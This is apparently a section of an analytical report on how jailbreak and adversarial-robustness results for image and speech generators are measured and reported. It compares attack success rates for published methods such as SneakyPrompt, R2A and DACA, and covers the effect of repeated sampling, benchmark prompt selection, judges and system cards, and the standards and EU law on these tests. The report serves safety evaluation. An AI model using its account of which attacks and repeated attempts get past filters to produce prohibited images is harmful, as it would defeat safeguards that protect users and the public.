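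Repeating a request unchanged can work about as well as a sophisticated attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 requests from the earlier study to Llama 2 7B Chat unaltered, 50 times each at a high temperature. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 attack methods in the earlier study reached 88% with about the same number of attempts, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little. Anyone who claims that an attack works over many attempts should show that it beats sending the unaltered request the same number of times.

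These experiments used language models, but the same arithmetic applies to image and speech models that sample their outputs. It also applies to the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless images, independently each time, a system that never produces a prohibited image will seem to fail on 64% of requests after 20 attempts at each.

### Eleven attacks under two sets of conditions

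Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *PixJail*, measured how much test conditions matter for image models. They had language-model agents write test code from published papers, and people checked the code. The researchers ran eleven attack methods twice, once under the conditions of each method's original paper and once under a shared protocol with the same requests, filter and judge for every method.

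The table covers the six methods whose own conditions used Stable Diffusion 1.4. Every column is for that model except the last, which is for GPT-image-2, the OpenAI model behind ChatGPT Images 2.0.

| Method | Measure in the original paper | Published rate | Re-run, own conditions | Shared protocol, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Shared protocol, GPT-image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | Filter bypass | 100% | 100% | 53.0% | 0.0% |
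| JailFuzzer | Filter bypass | 100% | 100% | 50.3% | 1.1% |
| HTS | Filter bypass | 81.5% | 89.4% | 64.1% | 2.7% |
| R2A | Success in one attempt | 90% | 73.9% | 92.3% | 3.9% |
| DiffZOO | Success in one attempt | 59% | 59.6% | 63.0% | 0.0% |
| DACA | Success in one attempt | 30% | 28.3% | 94.5% | 2.4% |

SneakyPrompt's 100% filter-bypass rate is consistent with its 53.0% under the shared protocol. The bypass rate counts any image that the filter lets through, whatever it shows, while the shared protocol also requires the judge to find that the image fulfils the original harmful request.

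DACA's rate moved in the opposite direction. Its published rate, measured under its own conditions, was the lowest of all eleven methods, but its rate on Stable Diffusion 1.4 under the shared protocol was the highest. The generator didn't change, so the difference must come from the requests, the filter, the judge or other details of the test.

Sheng and colleagues name several settings that can move the result:

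- how the software processes the prompt before generation
- the negative prompt, which lists what the picture should leave out
- the random seed
- the sampler, the procedure that removes noise step by step
- the version of the safety filter
- the judge's threshold for success.

They had no public code to work from, and they attribute the 16-point gap between R2A's published rate and their own to details like these. Their formula also divides by the number of "valid" prompts, so the rate depends on which prompts the tester discards.

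The re-runs under original conditions matched the published rates slightly less closely than the reported errors suggest. Sheng and colleagues report an average error of 2.1 percentage points and a median of zero, but in these figures, rates that came out too high cancel rates that came out too low. When direction is ignored, the average gap is 3.8 points and the median is 1.7. Their software also compares each result with the published rate and revises the code if the gap is too large, so close agreement shows that the published rate is achievable but isn't a fully independent check.

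A shared protocol makes attack success rates more comparable, but the comparison can still be invalid because the judge's error rates can differ between models. The main comparison in *PixJail* also has no row for unaltered requests, so it doesn't show how much each attack raises the success rate above theirs.

### Successes and failures as evidence

A verified successful attack proves that a system can fail under the test's threat model. In June 2026, B2B News' *ChatGPT safeguards questioned after violent image test* reported that Mindgard, a British security company, had got sexualised and graphically violent pictures from ChatGPT with a prompt that appeared harmless. According to Malwarebytes, Mindgard had told OpenAI in May. OpenAI later said it had acted on the findings. One such picture is enough to show that the safeguards could fail at the time, but not how often they failed or whether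 the same prompt still works.

A single prohibited image also can't show that a prompt exceeds the limit δ in the definition of resistance, unless δ is zero. The tester has to generate more images from the same prompt. If 3 of 10 new images are prohibited, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate for that prompt is above 8.7%, so a system with a limit of 5% has failed. The earlier images don't count towards the ten, because the tester chose the prompt for its success in producing them.

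Failed attempts do not show that further attempts would fail. In the experiment by Mansi and colleagues, a tester who stopped at 100 queries would have reported no successful attacks and missed the many that succeeded with more queries.

All eleven methods in *PixJail* succeeded less than 4% of the time on GPT-image-2, which is good evidence that OpenAI's safeguards stop most uses of these methods. But ten of the eleven date from 2025 or earlier, and all of them targeted Stable Diffusion and its variants under their original conditions. An attacker who can't see a model's internals may also have to prepare prompts on a different model and hope they work on the target. The rates don't show how well the safeguards would withstand an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence.

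In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested several filters on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with thousands of risky prompts. Without a filter, 79% of the prompts produced a prohibited picture. A list of banned words reduced that to 12%, lower than any other single filter did. The researchers had compiled the list for the same categories of prompt, which probably helped.

They then tested published attacks against the same filters. One attack had high success rates against the word list in several categories but did worst against a filter that classifies the whole prompt. Other attacks did well against that classifier. A developer who tested either filter only with an attack it blocks well would have thought it robust.

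Even an adaptive attack gives only a lower bound on what an adversary can achieve. However, a low attack success rate is more convincing evidence of robustness when the attackers knew the defence, had a realistic budget and tried hard to break it.

### How the choice of prompts changes the rate

Benchmarks are meant to make tests comparable by fixing a list of prompts. In *JailbreakDiffBench*, Jin, Weng and colleagues (2025) say the lack of standardised evaluation makes image systems harder to assess. Their benchmark has prompts and images labelled by people, and it tests filters and attacks separately, which makes it easier to tell a weak filter from a strong attack. Researchers can submit sets of attack prompts to a public leaderboard. In the supplement, they call the project an initial step towards standardisation.

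The choice of prompt list has a large effect on the measured success rate. When Zhang and colleagues ran six collections of risky prompts through the same evaluation procedure, the share of prohibited images ranged from 32% for I2P, an older collection, to 74% for their own. Both figures can be accurate because they estimate the success probability for different distributions of requests.

T2I-RiskyPrompt scores so high largely because of how it selected its prompts. It collected 12,251, rewrote them for clarity and removed near-duplicates. It then generated images with Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX and dropped prompts whose images lacked the intended content, which left 6,432 prompts in 14 categories. A prompt counts as successful if the judge flags at least one of two images, so a prompt that produces a flagged image half the time has a 75% chance of counting as successful.

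The prompt selection complicates one of their main conclusions, that more capable generators are riskier. Stable Diffusion 3 had the highest average rate, at 92%, but it was also used to select the prompts, which probably explains part of its lead. The conclusion may well be right, because HiDream and Janus-Pro, which were not used in the selection, scored 90% and 89%, against 79% for the much older Stable Diffusion 1.4.

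An average over categories can also hide the differences between models that matter most to an operator. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and PixArt have similar averages, 79% and 77%, but their rates for explicit pornography are 98% and 21%. An operator concerned mainly about sexual content should strongly prefer PixArt, but one worried about gore should not, because PixArt's rate for bloody content is 91%, compared with 68% for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

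Some collections select even more strictly. *InGuard* notes that the Six-CD benchmark keeps a prompt only if at least four of five generated images are unsafe. This saves computing time by removing prompts that rarely work, but a persistent adversary may still want them. A prompt that succeeds 20% of the time has less than a 1% chance of passing the Six-CD filter, but an adversary who tries it 20 times has a 99% chance of at least one success.

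According to *InGuard*, most benchmarks record which risks a prompt carries and how often it triggers them, but not how severe the result is. An output showing a graze can therefore count the same as one showing a massacre. Most benchmarks also contain only risky prompts, so they can't show whether a system refuses harmless requests.

The same prompt collection can represent different threat models. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes the 4,703 prompts in I2P as jailbreak prompts. Zhang and colleagues trace them to Lexica, a public gallery of prompts from real users, many of whom may not have been attacking anything. The safety-steering paper also reports two success rates for I2P, one "line-level" and one "prompt-level", so "the attack success rate on I2P" could mean either one.

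### How instructions to testers change the rate

When testers write their own prompts, their instructions help determine the distribution of requests. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. Some instructions were a single sentence, while others were several hundred words long, with rules, worked examples and definitions of each harm.

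To measure the effect, they took instructions from five real exercises and adapted each one to three kinds of harm, at three levels of detail. A language model followed each of the 45 versions to write 100 attack prompts, which an automated procedure then refined and sent to five language models, including the one that wrote the attacks. After removing faulty responses, they had 20,812 results:

| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
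|---|---|
| With examples of the target behaviour | 21.7% |
| Without examples | 14.4% |
| With explicit definitions of harm | 15.1% |
| Without definitions | 18.7% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |

The figures for examples and definitions need caution because Feffer and colleagues compared instructions that happened to have them with instructions that didn't, rather than adding or removing them within the same instructions. With only five originals, some other difference could explain the result. Examples may also help a language model more than they would help a person.

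The evidence on the kind of harm is stronger because the researchers assigned it to testers. In their statistical model, a typical change in the kind of harm multiplied the odds of success by about 1.24, compared with about 1.31 for a typical change of target model. The kind of harm testers looked for therefore mattered almost as much as the model they attacked. All the measured factors together explained only about 10% of the variation in success between prompts.

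Describing the harm in more detail didn't reliably produce more successes. Against one well-guarded model, the success rate was 13.9% when the instructions asked for "physical harm" in general and about 5% when they were more specific. The rate may have been higher under the broad instructions partly because the task was easier, rather than because the attack was better, since testers could look for any physical harm that the model would discuss. In the terms of Chouldechova and colleagues, the success rates under broad and narrow instructions estimate different probabilities.

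The study tested language models using simulated testers, so the effect sizes may not hold for people who test image generators. The main lesson should still apply. If the instructions never mentioned gore, finding few gory pictures is weak evidence that a system resists producing them. Feffer and colleagues recommend that testers publish their instructions, or at least describe them where publication would help attackers.

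### What OpenAI's system cards disclose

Developers can test a whole system with its filters, including parts that outsiders can't inspect. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports a test with prompts written to produce images that violate the company's policy. An automated grader judged each image ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus. The test covered the standard mode and a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons before it generates an image.

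| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that violated policy | 685 | 464 |
| Violating images that both filters missed | 27 | 58 |
| Missed images as a share of violating images | 3.9% | 12.5% |
| Missed images as a share of all images | 0.9% | 0.8% |

Thinking mode looks three times worse when measured by the share of violating images missed, but slightly better when missed violations are measured as a share of all images. The filters caught a smaller proportion of violations in thinking mode, but there were far fewer to catch because OpenAI trained that mode to turn harmful requests into safe pictures. Claims about the filters should therefore use the first measure (12.5%), and claims about the system should use the second (0.8%).

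The standard-mode test used one image per prompt, so it doesn't show what a persistent user could obtain. If attempts are independent, a single-attempt rate of 0.9% could mean that anywhere from 0.9% to 16% of the prompts would produce at least one undetected violation in 20 attempts. OpenAI ran the thinking-mode prompts more than once, but only to collect enough violations to measure the filters, and it pooled the results instead of reporting them for each prompt.

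OpenAI's September 2026 card for Images 2.5 compares two new models, Sunburst and Flare, with Images 2.0 on a fixed set of adversarial prompts. (OpenAI has since published a card for Images 2.6.) Undetected violations made up 1.09% of results for Sunburst, 1.41% for Flare and 1.64% for Images 2.0. OpenAI reports that none of these differences is statistically significant. The figure for Images 2.0 is nearly twice the 0.9% in its own card, which suggests that the prompts, the grading or the safeguards changed between the tests. Comparing Sunburst's 1.09% with the earlier 0.9% would make the new model look worse than Images 2.0, although the direct comparison slightly favours it.

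The results by category are based on small numbers of prompts. OpenAI reports no undetected extremist images from either new model, but the percentages in that row are consistent with a set of as few as 39 prompts. If the set was that small, a true rate of 7% would still be compatible with a perfect score. OpenAI warns that sample sizes vary between categories and that its automated labels may contain errors.

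These cards are more informative than a bare claim of safety because they separate the generator's failures from the filters' and state that the rates don't apply to ordinary use. But neither card includes the test prompts, compares the grader with human judges, or says whether the prompts were designed to defeat the current safeguards. They also don't say how often the system refuses harmless requests, so a reader can't tell how much the safeguards hinder ordinary users. OpenAI did publish that rate for GPT-4o's image generator in 2025.

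Readers also cannot rank companies by comparing these rates with results from other tests. XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* gives Google's Nano Banana Pro a safe rate of 52% on the T2ISafety benchmark and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 a rate of 40%. OpenAI reports 99% for Images 2.0, but it used its own prompts, policy and grader. OpenAI's higher figure could come from better safeguards, a different test or both.

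### What a report needs to state

Chouldechova and colleagues found that many papers define their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the published code. Readers often can't correct a bad comparison afterwards unless the testers kept detailed records of each attempt. Combining their recommendations with the problems above, a report needs to state:

- the success criterion, including whether the output has to match the adversary's original request or only break a rule
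- the source of the requests, the number in each category, and any models that helped to select them (for speech, this covers both the scripts and the reference recordings)
- the instructions that human or automated testers received
- the version of the generator, the filters in place, the date, and settings such as the sampler, negative prompt and seeds
- what the adversary knew and could do, and whether anyone designed the attack against this particular defence
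- the number of attempts per request and the rule for combining them, preferably with the results for each request
- the judge, its threshold, and its error rates against human labels for each system and each attack
- the denominator, and how the tester counted refusals, damaged outputs and discarded requests
- the number of successes, with a margin of error
- the success rate of unaltered requests with the same number of attempts
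- how often the system fulfils ordinary requests, and how often it wrongly refuses them.

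## Why no common standard has been adopted

Testers currently make each of these reporting choices themselves, whereas a common standard would settle some of them for everyone. At a minimum, it could provide a shared vocabulary, so that "black-box" means the same thing in every paper. A test procedure would also fix the steps, such as which prompts to send and how to count the results. A definition with a pass mark would state what result is good enough, for example that no permitted prompt may produce gore more than 1% of the time.

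As of late 2026, there is some shared vocabulary for adversarial robustness in image and speech generators, and there are several competing test procedures, but no definition with a pass mark has been generally adopted.

### What the standards bodies offer

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by NIST, the US standards institute, provides the fullest vocabulary. It classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For generative systems it adds the goal of "misuse enablement", which means getting round the owner's restrictions on the system's use.

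This category is close to the adversary in the definition of resistance, but narrower. It excludes a fraudster who clones a stranger's voice on a service with no rules about voices, because he hasn't bypassed anything. It also excludes an ordinary user who gets a gory picture by accident.

Slides by Vassilev list text-to-image models among the generative systems in the taxonomy, but the report by Vassilev and colleagues mentions them only in passing. The jailbreak benchmarks it lists all test models that write text. Vassilev and colleagues also decline to recommend an acceptable level of risk because it depends so much on the application. They write that results in the field are "routinely incomparable" because papers use different assumptions and methods. A shared vocabulary helps laboratories describe these differences, but they still have to agree on which assumptions to use.

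ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, come closer to a test procedure with their 24029 series on neural networks. The first part, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), gives an overview of existing methods. The second, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), covers formal methods, which prove that a network has a property. ISO/IEC circulated a draft of a third part, on statistical methods, for comment in December 2025 and listed it as awaiting formal approval by June 2026.

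The December draft defines adversarial robustness as the ability to keep giving correct outputs when someone slightly changes the input to cause an error. Its suggested measure is the misclassification rate under a fixed maximum change. This is the definition used for classifiers, and an image generator has no misclassification rate. The draft also defines stability as "invariant output" under specified changes. Taken literally, that definition would rule out every image model that samples its output.

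Other parts of the draft are easier to adapt. One example swaps neighbouring letters in a text and checks whether the output changes. Another method estimates the probability that a network violates a chosen property and compares it with a critical value. ProTIP does much the same for image models, so a tester could probably fit it into the ISO procedure by treating the whole distribution of pictures as the output. But the organisation that runs the assessment chooses the critical value, and only has to set it in advance and justify it. One company could require 70% of misspellings to leave the pictures unchanged and another 95%, and both would have followed the procedure. Resistance is harder to fit into the procedure, because an adversary who writes a prompt from scratch hasn't changed an original.

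MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, has a test procedure for jailbreaks. According to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*, the procedure covers text prompts and prompts that combine text with an image, and in both cases the system replies in text. MLCommons first measures how a system responds to hazardous prompts from a naive user, then attacks it. The "resilience gap" is the fall in the share of acceptable responses, so a drop from 80% to 60% is a gap of 20 percentage points. MLCommons tested 39 text models on 1,200 prompts and reports that all of them scored worse under attack. In June 2026 MLCommons still labelled this version, 0.5, a draft.

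The MLCommons procedure could also work for images or speech with new prompts and a new judge, and it includes a baseline, which many tests of image attacks lack. But the gap between a model's failure rates with and without an attack would be a poor pass mark on its own. An image model that draws gore for 90% of requests, attacked or not, has a gap of zero, so it would score better than one whose rate rises from 1% to 5% under attack, a gap of 4 points. MLCommons also keeps its attacks secret to protect the benchmark, so outsiders can't check how strong they are.

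Academic researchers have built testing procedures specifically for image models, though Jin and colleagues designed JailbreakDiffBench to cover video generators as well. *T2ISafety* (2025) has 68,000 labelled pictures and divides risks into 44 categories, compared with 14 in T2I-RiskyPrompt and 11 in UnsafeBench. A developer can choose the benchmark on which its model scores best, and scores on different benchmarks cannot be converted into one another. For speech, the closest to a common test is Seed-TTS-eval, which involves no adversary.

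### The argument from language models

Rando and colleagues offer an explanation for why a field like this lacks a common standard. Their position paper, released in 2025 and included in the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, argues that research on attacks and defences has moved to problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the old classifier problems. They support this with six case studies of language models, on topics including jailbreaks and the removal of knowledge from trained models. Their premises therefore need separate checks for images, scripts and voice recordings.

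#### Success is hard to define

Nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer, so researchers often use a second language model as the judge. Rando and colleagues warn that a filter built like the judge can then score well without being effective. The same circularity arises when researchers use NudeNet, a nudity detector, both to guide an image defence and to score it.

In one respect, pictures are easier to judge than text. Rando and colleagues note that people without expertise struggle to tell whether instructions for a bomb would work, whereas most people can see that a picture shows an open wound. It is harder to decide which pictures count as unsafe, and the people who labelled UnsafeBench often disagreed. For some content, a standard could set a rule, such as a list of body parts that may not appear, even if many people would have chosen a different list.

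For speech, a standard for accurate reading under attack looks feasible because existing tools can compare a transcript with the script. A standard for consent would be harder to set because it would need records as well as audio.

#### The attack space has no natural bound

Attacks on language models have no limit equivalent to the norm ball, and Rando and colleagues add that attackers may now change the model itself. Allowing this would have been pointless for classifiers, since anyone who can retrain a classifier can make it inaccurate. But someone who wants harmful text from a language model, or gore from an image model, doesn't mind if retraining makes the model worse at everything else. Measuring the time an attack takes, as Creţu and colleagues propose, is one way to restore a limit.

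Without a bound, it is also unclear which attacks should count. Rando and colleagues give the example of asking a chatbot to repeat harmful text the user supplied, which technically produces harmful output but reveals no meaningful new vulnerability. Repeating the user's text, however, is the entire function of a text-to-speech model. A speech standard would have to specify whether reading a prohibited script aloud is a failure before anyone could measure how often it happens.

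A norm ball could still bound changes to a reference recording, but not a fraudster's use of an unaltered one.

Some researchers think the attacker usually assumed is already too strong. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, examine a published attack on software that looks for improper access to hospital records. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who somehow has white-box access to the software and knows much of the hospital's access log. In the partial-knowledge version, the attacker knows roughly 25,000 requests from a single week. Eykholt and colleagues estimate that a doctor who worked all seven days would see about 140.

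They argue that such assumptions consider the model in isolation, while real systems can detect an attacker's preparations. This suggests a limit on the number of attempts, which the argument about language models omits. A hosted image service can cap each customer's attempts and investigate anyone who sends hundreds of refused prompts, so a standard for systems could reasonably assume such a limit, but a standard for downloadable weights could not.

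#### Strong attacks are hard to find

A researcher can attack an image classifier by calculating which small change to each pixel most increases the error, making that change, and repeating. Prompts are made of separate words or characters, so this method works much less well on them. There is also no formula for harmfulness that the search could maximise. Rando and colleagues cite evidence from 2024 that people still found better attacks on language models than automated methods did. If the best attacks depend on human ingenuity, a standard test can't specify an algorithm and treat its result as close to the worst case.

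The premise applies to image prompts, which are also text. Learned encodings did better than prompts in some of Lu and colleagues' tests, but a standard built on them would test models against an adversary that a hosted service may never face.

For text-to-speech models, the difficulty of finding an attack also depends on which input is attacked. Li and colleagues' results suggest that strong attacks on an undefended speaker encoder are easy to find with white-box access. An attack through the script requires no search if the model has no filters. Once a provider adds a text filter, finding a successful attack becomes as hard as it is for language models.

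#### Closed systems change without notice

Companies update many leading language models without announcing it, so a second laboratory may be testing a different system from the first. Rando and colleagues say this makes it nearly impossible to reproduce results or compare methods properly.

Commercial image services have the same problem, which may explain part of the difference between OpenAI's two measurements of Images 2.0. Researchers can avoid it by using open models, whose files stay the same. For this reason, much of the literature still uses Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022, but attacks that usually work on it almost never work on GPT-image-2. A benchmark on a frozen model is repeatable but may reveal little about the services people use.

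A standard could deal with part of this by making results expire. ISO/IEC's draft already calls for regular reassessment once a system is in use, more often where the risk is high. The company that owns the system can reassess it, but outsiders would still have to trust the company about which version it tested.

### What the classifier benchmarks achieved

Classifier researchers agreed to study robustness inside a norm ball, although they knew this problem was incomplete. Rando and colleagues describe such robustness as necessary but not sufficient for real robustness. The shared problem was still useful because researchers could compare two defences by testing them with the same images and the same ball.

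*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of training classifiers to withstand random changes to a picture, rather than changes an attacker chooses. Earlier papers had used different sets of measurements and had compared their new methods with only a few kinds of adversarial training, the older technique of training on attacked examples. *PRBench* applied the same tests to 13 training methods, using 229 models and seven datasets.

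In most cases adversarial training also did better against random changes, although researchers designed it for deliberately chosen ones. The newer methods usually kept more accuracy on unaltered pictures. Comparing the earlier papers could not have shown this, because their measurements differed.

A common standard didn't make the underlying problem easy, as the remaining failures on CIFAR-10 show.

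### Two narrow problems for generators

A similar benchmark for image models could start with character edits. It would fix a list of captions, allow every one-letter change that doesn't create a new English word, and specify the number of pictures per prompt, the judge and the largest acceptable drop in quality. Nearly any stable model would pass. The same edits could test resistance, since a system that refuses a request for gore shouldn't produce the picture when one letter is changed.

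Developers could do well on a test of character edits too easily. A spelling corrector in front of the model would undo many of the edits, and even a simple one helped in ProTIP's experiments, but the system would be no better at handling a rewritten request. By contrast, Rando and colleagues say researchers studied the norm ball partly because it was hard enough to drive progress. Character edits would make a good standard for stability, where the aim is to correct typos, but a weak one for resistance.

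Erasing one concept is a harder problem. Suppose the organisers choose aeroplanes, publish one image model, and allow any prompt up to a fixed length. Researchers submit edited versions of the model that should no longer draw aeroplanes but still draw a list of other things. Anyone may then submit prompts to make the edited models draw aeroplanes. Each edited model's score is the success rate of the best prompt so far, which can only go up as attackers find better prompts.

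Rando and colleagues' case study of "unlearning" in language models points to a problem with this plan. Unlearning used to have a precise goal, which was to remove the influence of one training example so that the model was indistinguishable from one that had never seen it. There is no such reference point for a concept, because a model learns about it from many examples that also teach it other things. A model that has unlearned aeroplanes should presumably still draw airports, but it isn't obvious whether it should be allowed to draw a glider.

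The organisers could settle this with a written list, because the test depends only on what the model draws, not on what it retains internally. The result would show which erasure method holds up best on one agreed task, which is hard to tell from papers that use different concepts, attacks and judges. It wouldn't show how well a commercial service resists requests for gore.

Rando and colleagues themselves recommend this sort of work. They think a paper should state whether it aims to expose a real security problem or to advance scientific understanding. They accept fuzzy definitions for exposing a problem when the potential harm is clear and immediate, but they want scientific work to use formal, narrow problems. They also acknowledge that the field could have set such problems for language models, for example by limiting attackers to a prefix of fixed length, but largely chose to study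 unbounded attackers. A narrow benchmark is therefore lacking partly because of researchers' preferences, which they could change without first solving any of the difficulties above.

### Reasons to be less pessimistic

Rando and colleagues also answer three more optimistic views.

Preventing harmful output may be easier than classifying inputs correctly, because a model should never produce certain things whatever the context. A counterargument is that a model can express the same harmful information in many ways, and users can split a harmful request into innocent questions. The first argument is more convincing for a single gory picture, which a children's app can ban in every context. It is least convincing for voices, because consent depends on the context.

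Another view is that layers of filters may reduce the risk enough. Rando and colleagues accept that such layers protect users but worry that complicated, secret systems prevent rigorous testing. Eykholt and colleagues put more weight on the protection, since each layer can slow an attacker and give the defender time to react. Both points seem right, which implies that a company's system can be quite safe while outsiders can do little to confirm it.

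Rando and colleagues think newer models may already be harder to attack on average, but see little improvement against the best attacks. A benchmark that reports an average over fixed prompts would record any average improvement, but could fail to show that the best attacks still work nearly as well as before.

### One definition or a required format

A common standard for adversarial robustness would need numbers that suit every product, and these are difficult to choose. A standards body could write one fixed definition with a set of allowed inputs, a success criterion, a budget for the adversary and a pass mark, which anyone could then use to check whether a model passes.

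The two versions of GPT-4o's image generator that OpenAI tested in 2025 show how much depends on those numbers.

| Highest permitted rates | Filters alone (4.5% violations, 5.9% wrong refusals) | Filters and chat-model refusals (2.9% violations, 14.4% wrong refusals) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% violations, 10% wrong refusals | Pass | Fail |
| 3% violations, 15% wrong refusals | Fail | Pass |
| 3% violations, 10% wrong refusals | Fail | Fail |

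Neither version is better in both respects. Vassilev and colleagues make the general point that testers should measure such properties together, and that there is usually no mathematically best trade-off between them. Developers of a children's app would want a different row of this table from developers of a tool for horror illustrators. Setting a pass mark therefore requires a judgement about how much harm is acceptable, and better attacks and better judges can inform that judgement but can't replace it.

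The alternative is a required format in which every claim of robustness states its threat model, success criterion, judge, number of attempts and the other items that a test report needs. An audiobook company and an image service could both use this format without agreeing on what counts as harmful.

A format also allows some comparisons between tests that differ. Suppose two companies use the same requests, attack and judge. Company A reports that 4% of requests succeed within 20 attempts, and Company B reports that 6% succeed in one. Extra attempts can't lower the success rate, so A did better at both one attempt and 20. If A had reported 10%, a reader couldn't tell which company did better, because B's rate over 20 independent attempts could be anywhere from 6% to 71%. A reader who saw only "4%" and "6%" wouldn't know whether the tests were similar enough to compare at all.

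The weakness of a reporting format is that it sets no pass mark. A company could honestly report a test against an adversary who knows nothing about the model and gets one attempt, and many customers would read only the headline figure. Publishing every detail of an attack may also help future attackers, which is a reason to share some details with independent testers in confidence instead.

A required reporting format still seems the better place to start. ISO/IEC's draft already requires organisations to document the intended use, the changes they test and the thresholds they choose, so adding prompts, attempts and judges would be a modest step. The difficulty of defining harm does not explain why papers omit the number of attempts. Fixed definitions for particular harms and products could follow once people have comparable results to use in choosing a pass mark.

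### What European law adds

The EU's AI Act creates duties that would be easier to apply with a common standard. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of robustness and to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their outputs. The second requirement fits someone who sabotages another customer's voice recording better than it fits a customer who asks for gory images.

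"EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (*The National Law Review*, July 2026) reports that an amending law has moved the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Many image and speech generators will fall outside these duties, because generating images or speech doesn't in itself make a system high-risk.

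The European Commission has asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk systems, including their robustness. Once the EU's Official Journal lists such a standard, a system that meets it is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. These standards could give "appropriate" a more definite meaning, though they mainly cover high-risk systems rather than generators as such.

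Since 2 August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing. This duty covers a picture or voice generator if it is part of such a model, as it may be when a company builds image generation into a large chat model. The field hasn't yet agreed on standardised protocols for these outputs, so although a provider can document a serious test, it has to choose the prompts, the judge and the number of attempts itself.

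The amending law also bans certain AI-generated intimate imagery and AI-generated child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026. This fixes part of the success criterion s, since companies can no longer decide for themselves whether to allow such output. The ban does not specify which prompts a tester should try, how many pictures to generate, or who should judge them. If a company takes the ban to mean that the permitted probability δ is zero, no amount of sampling can prove compliance.
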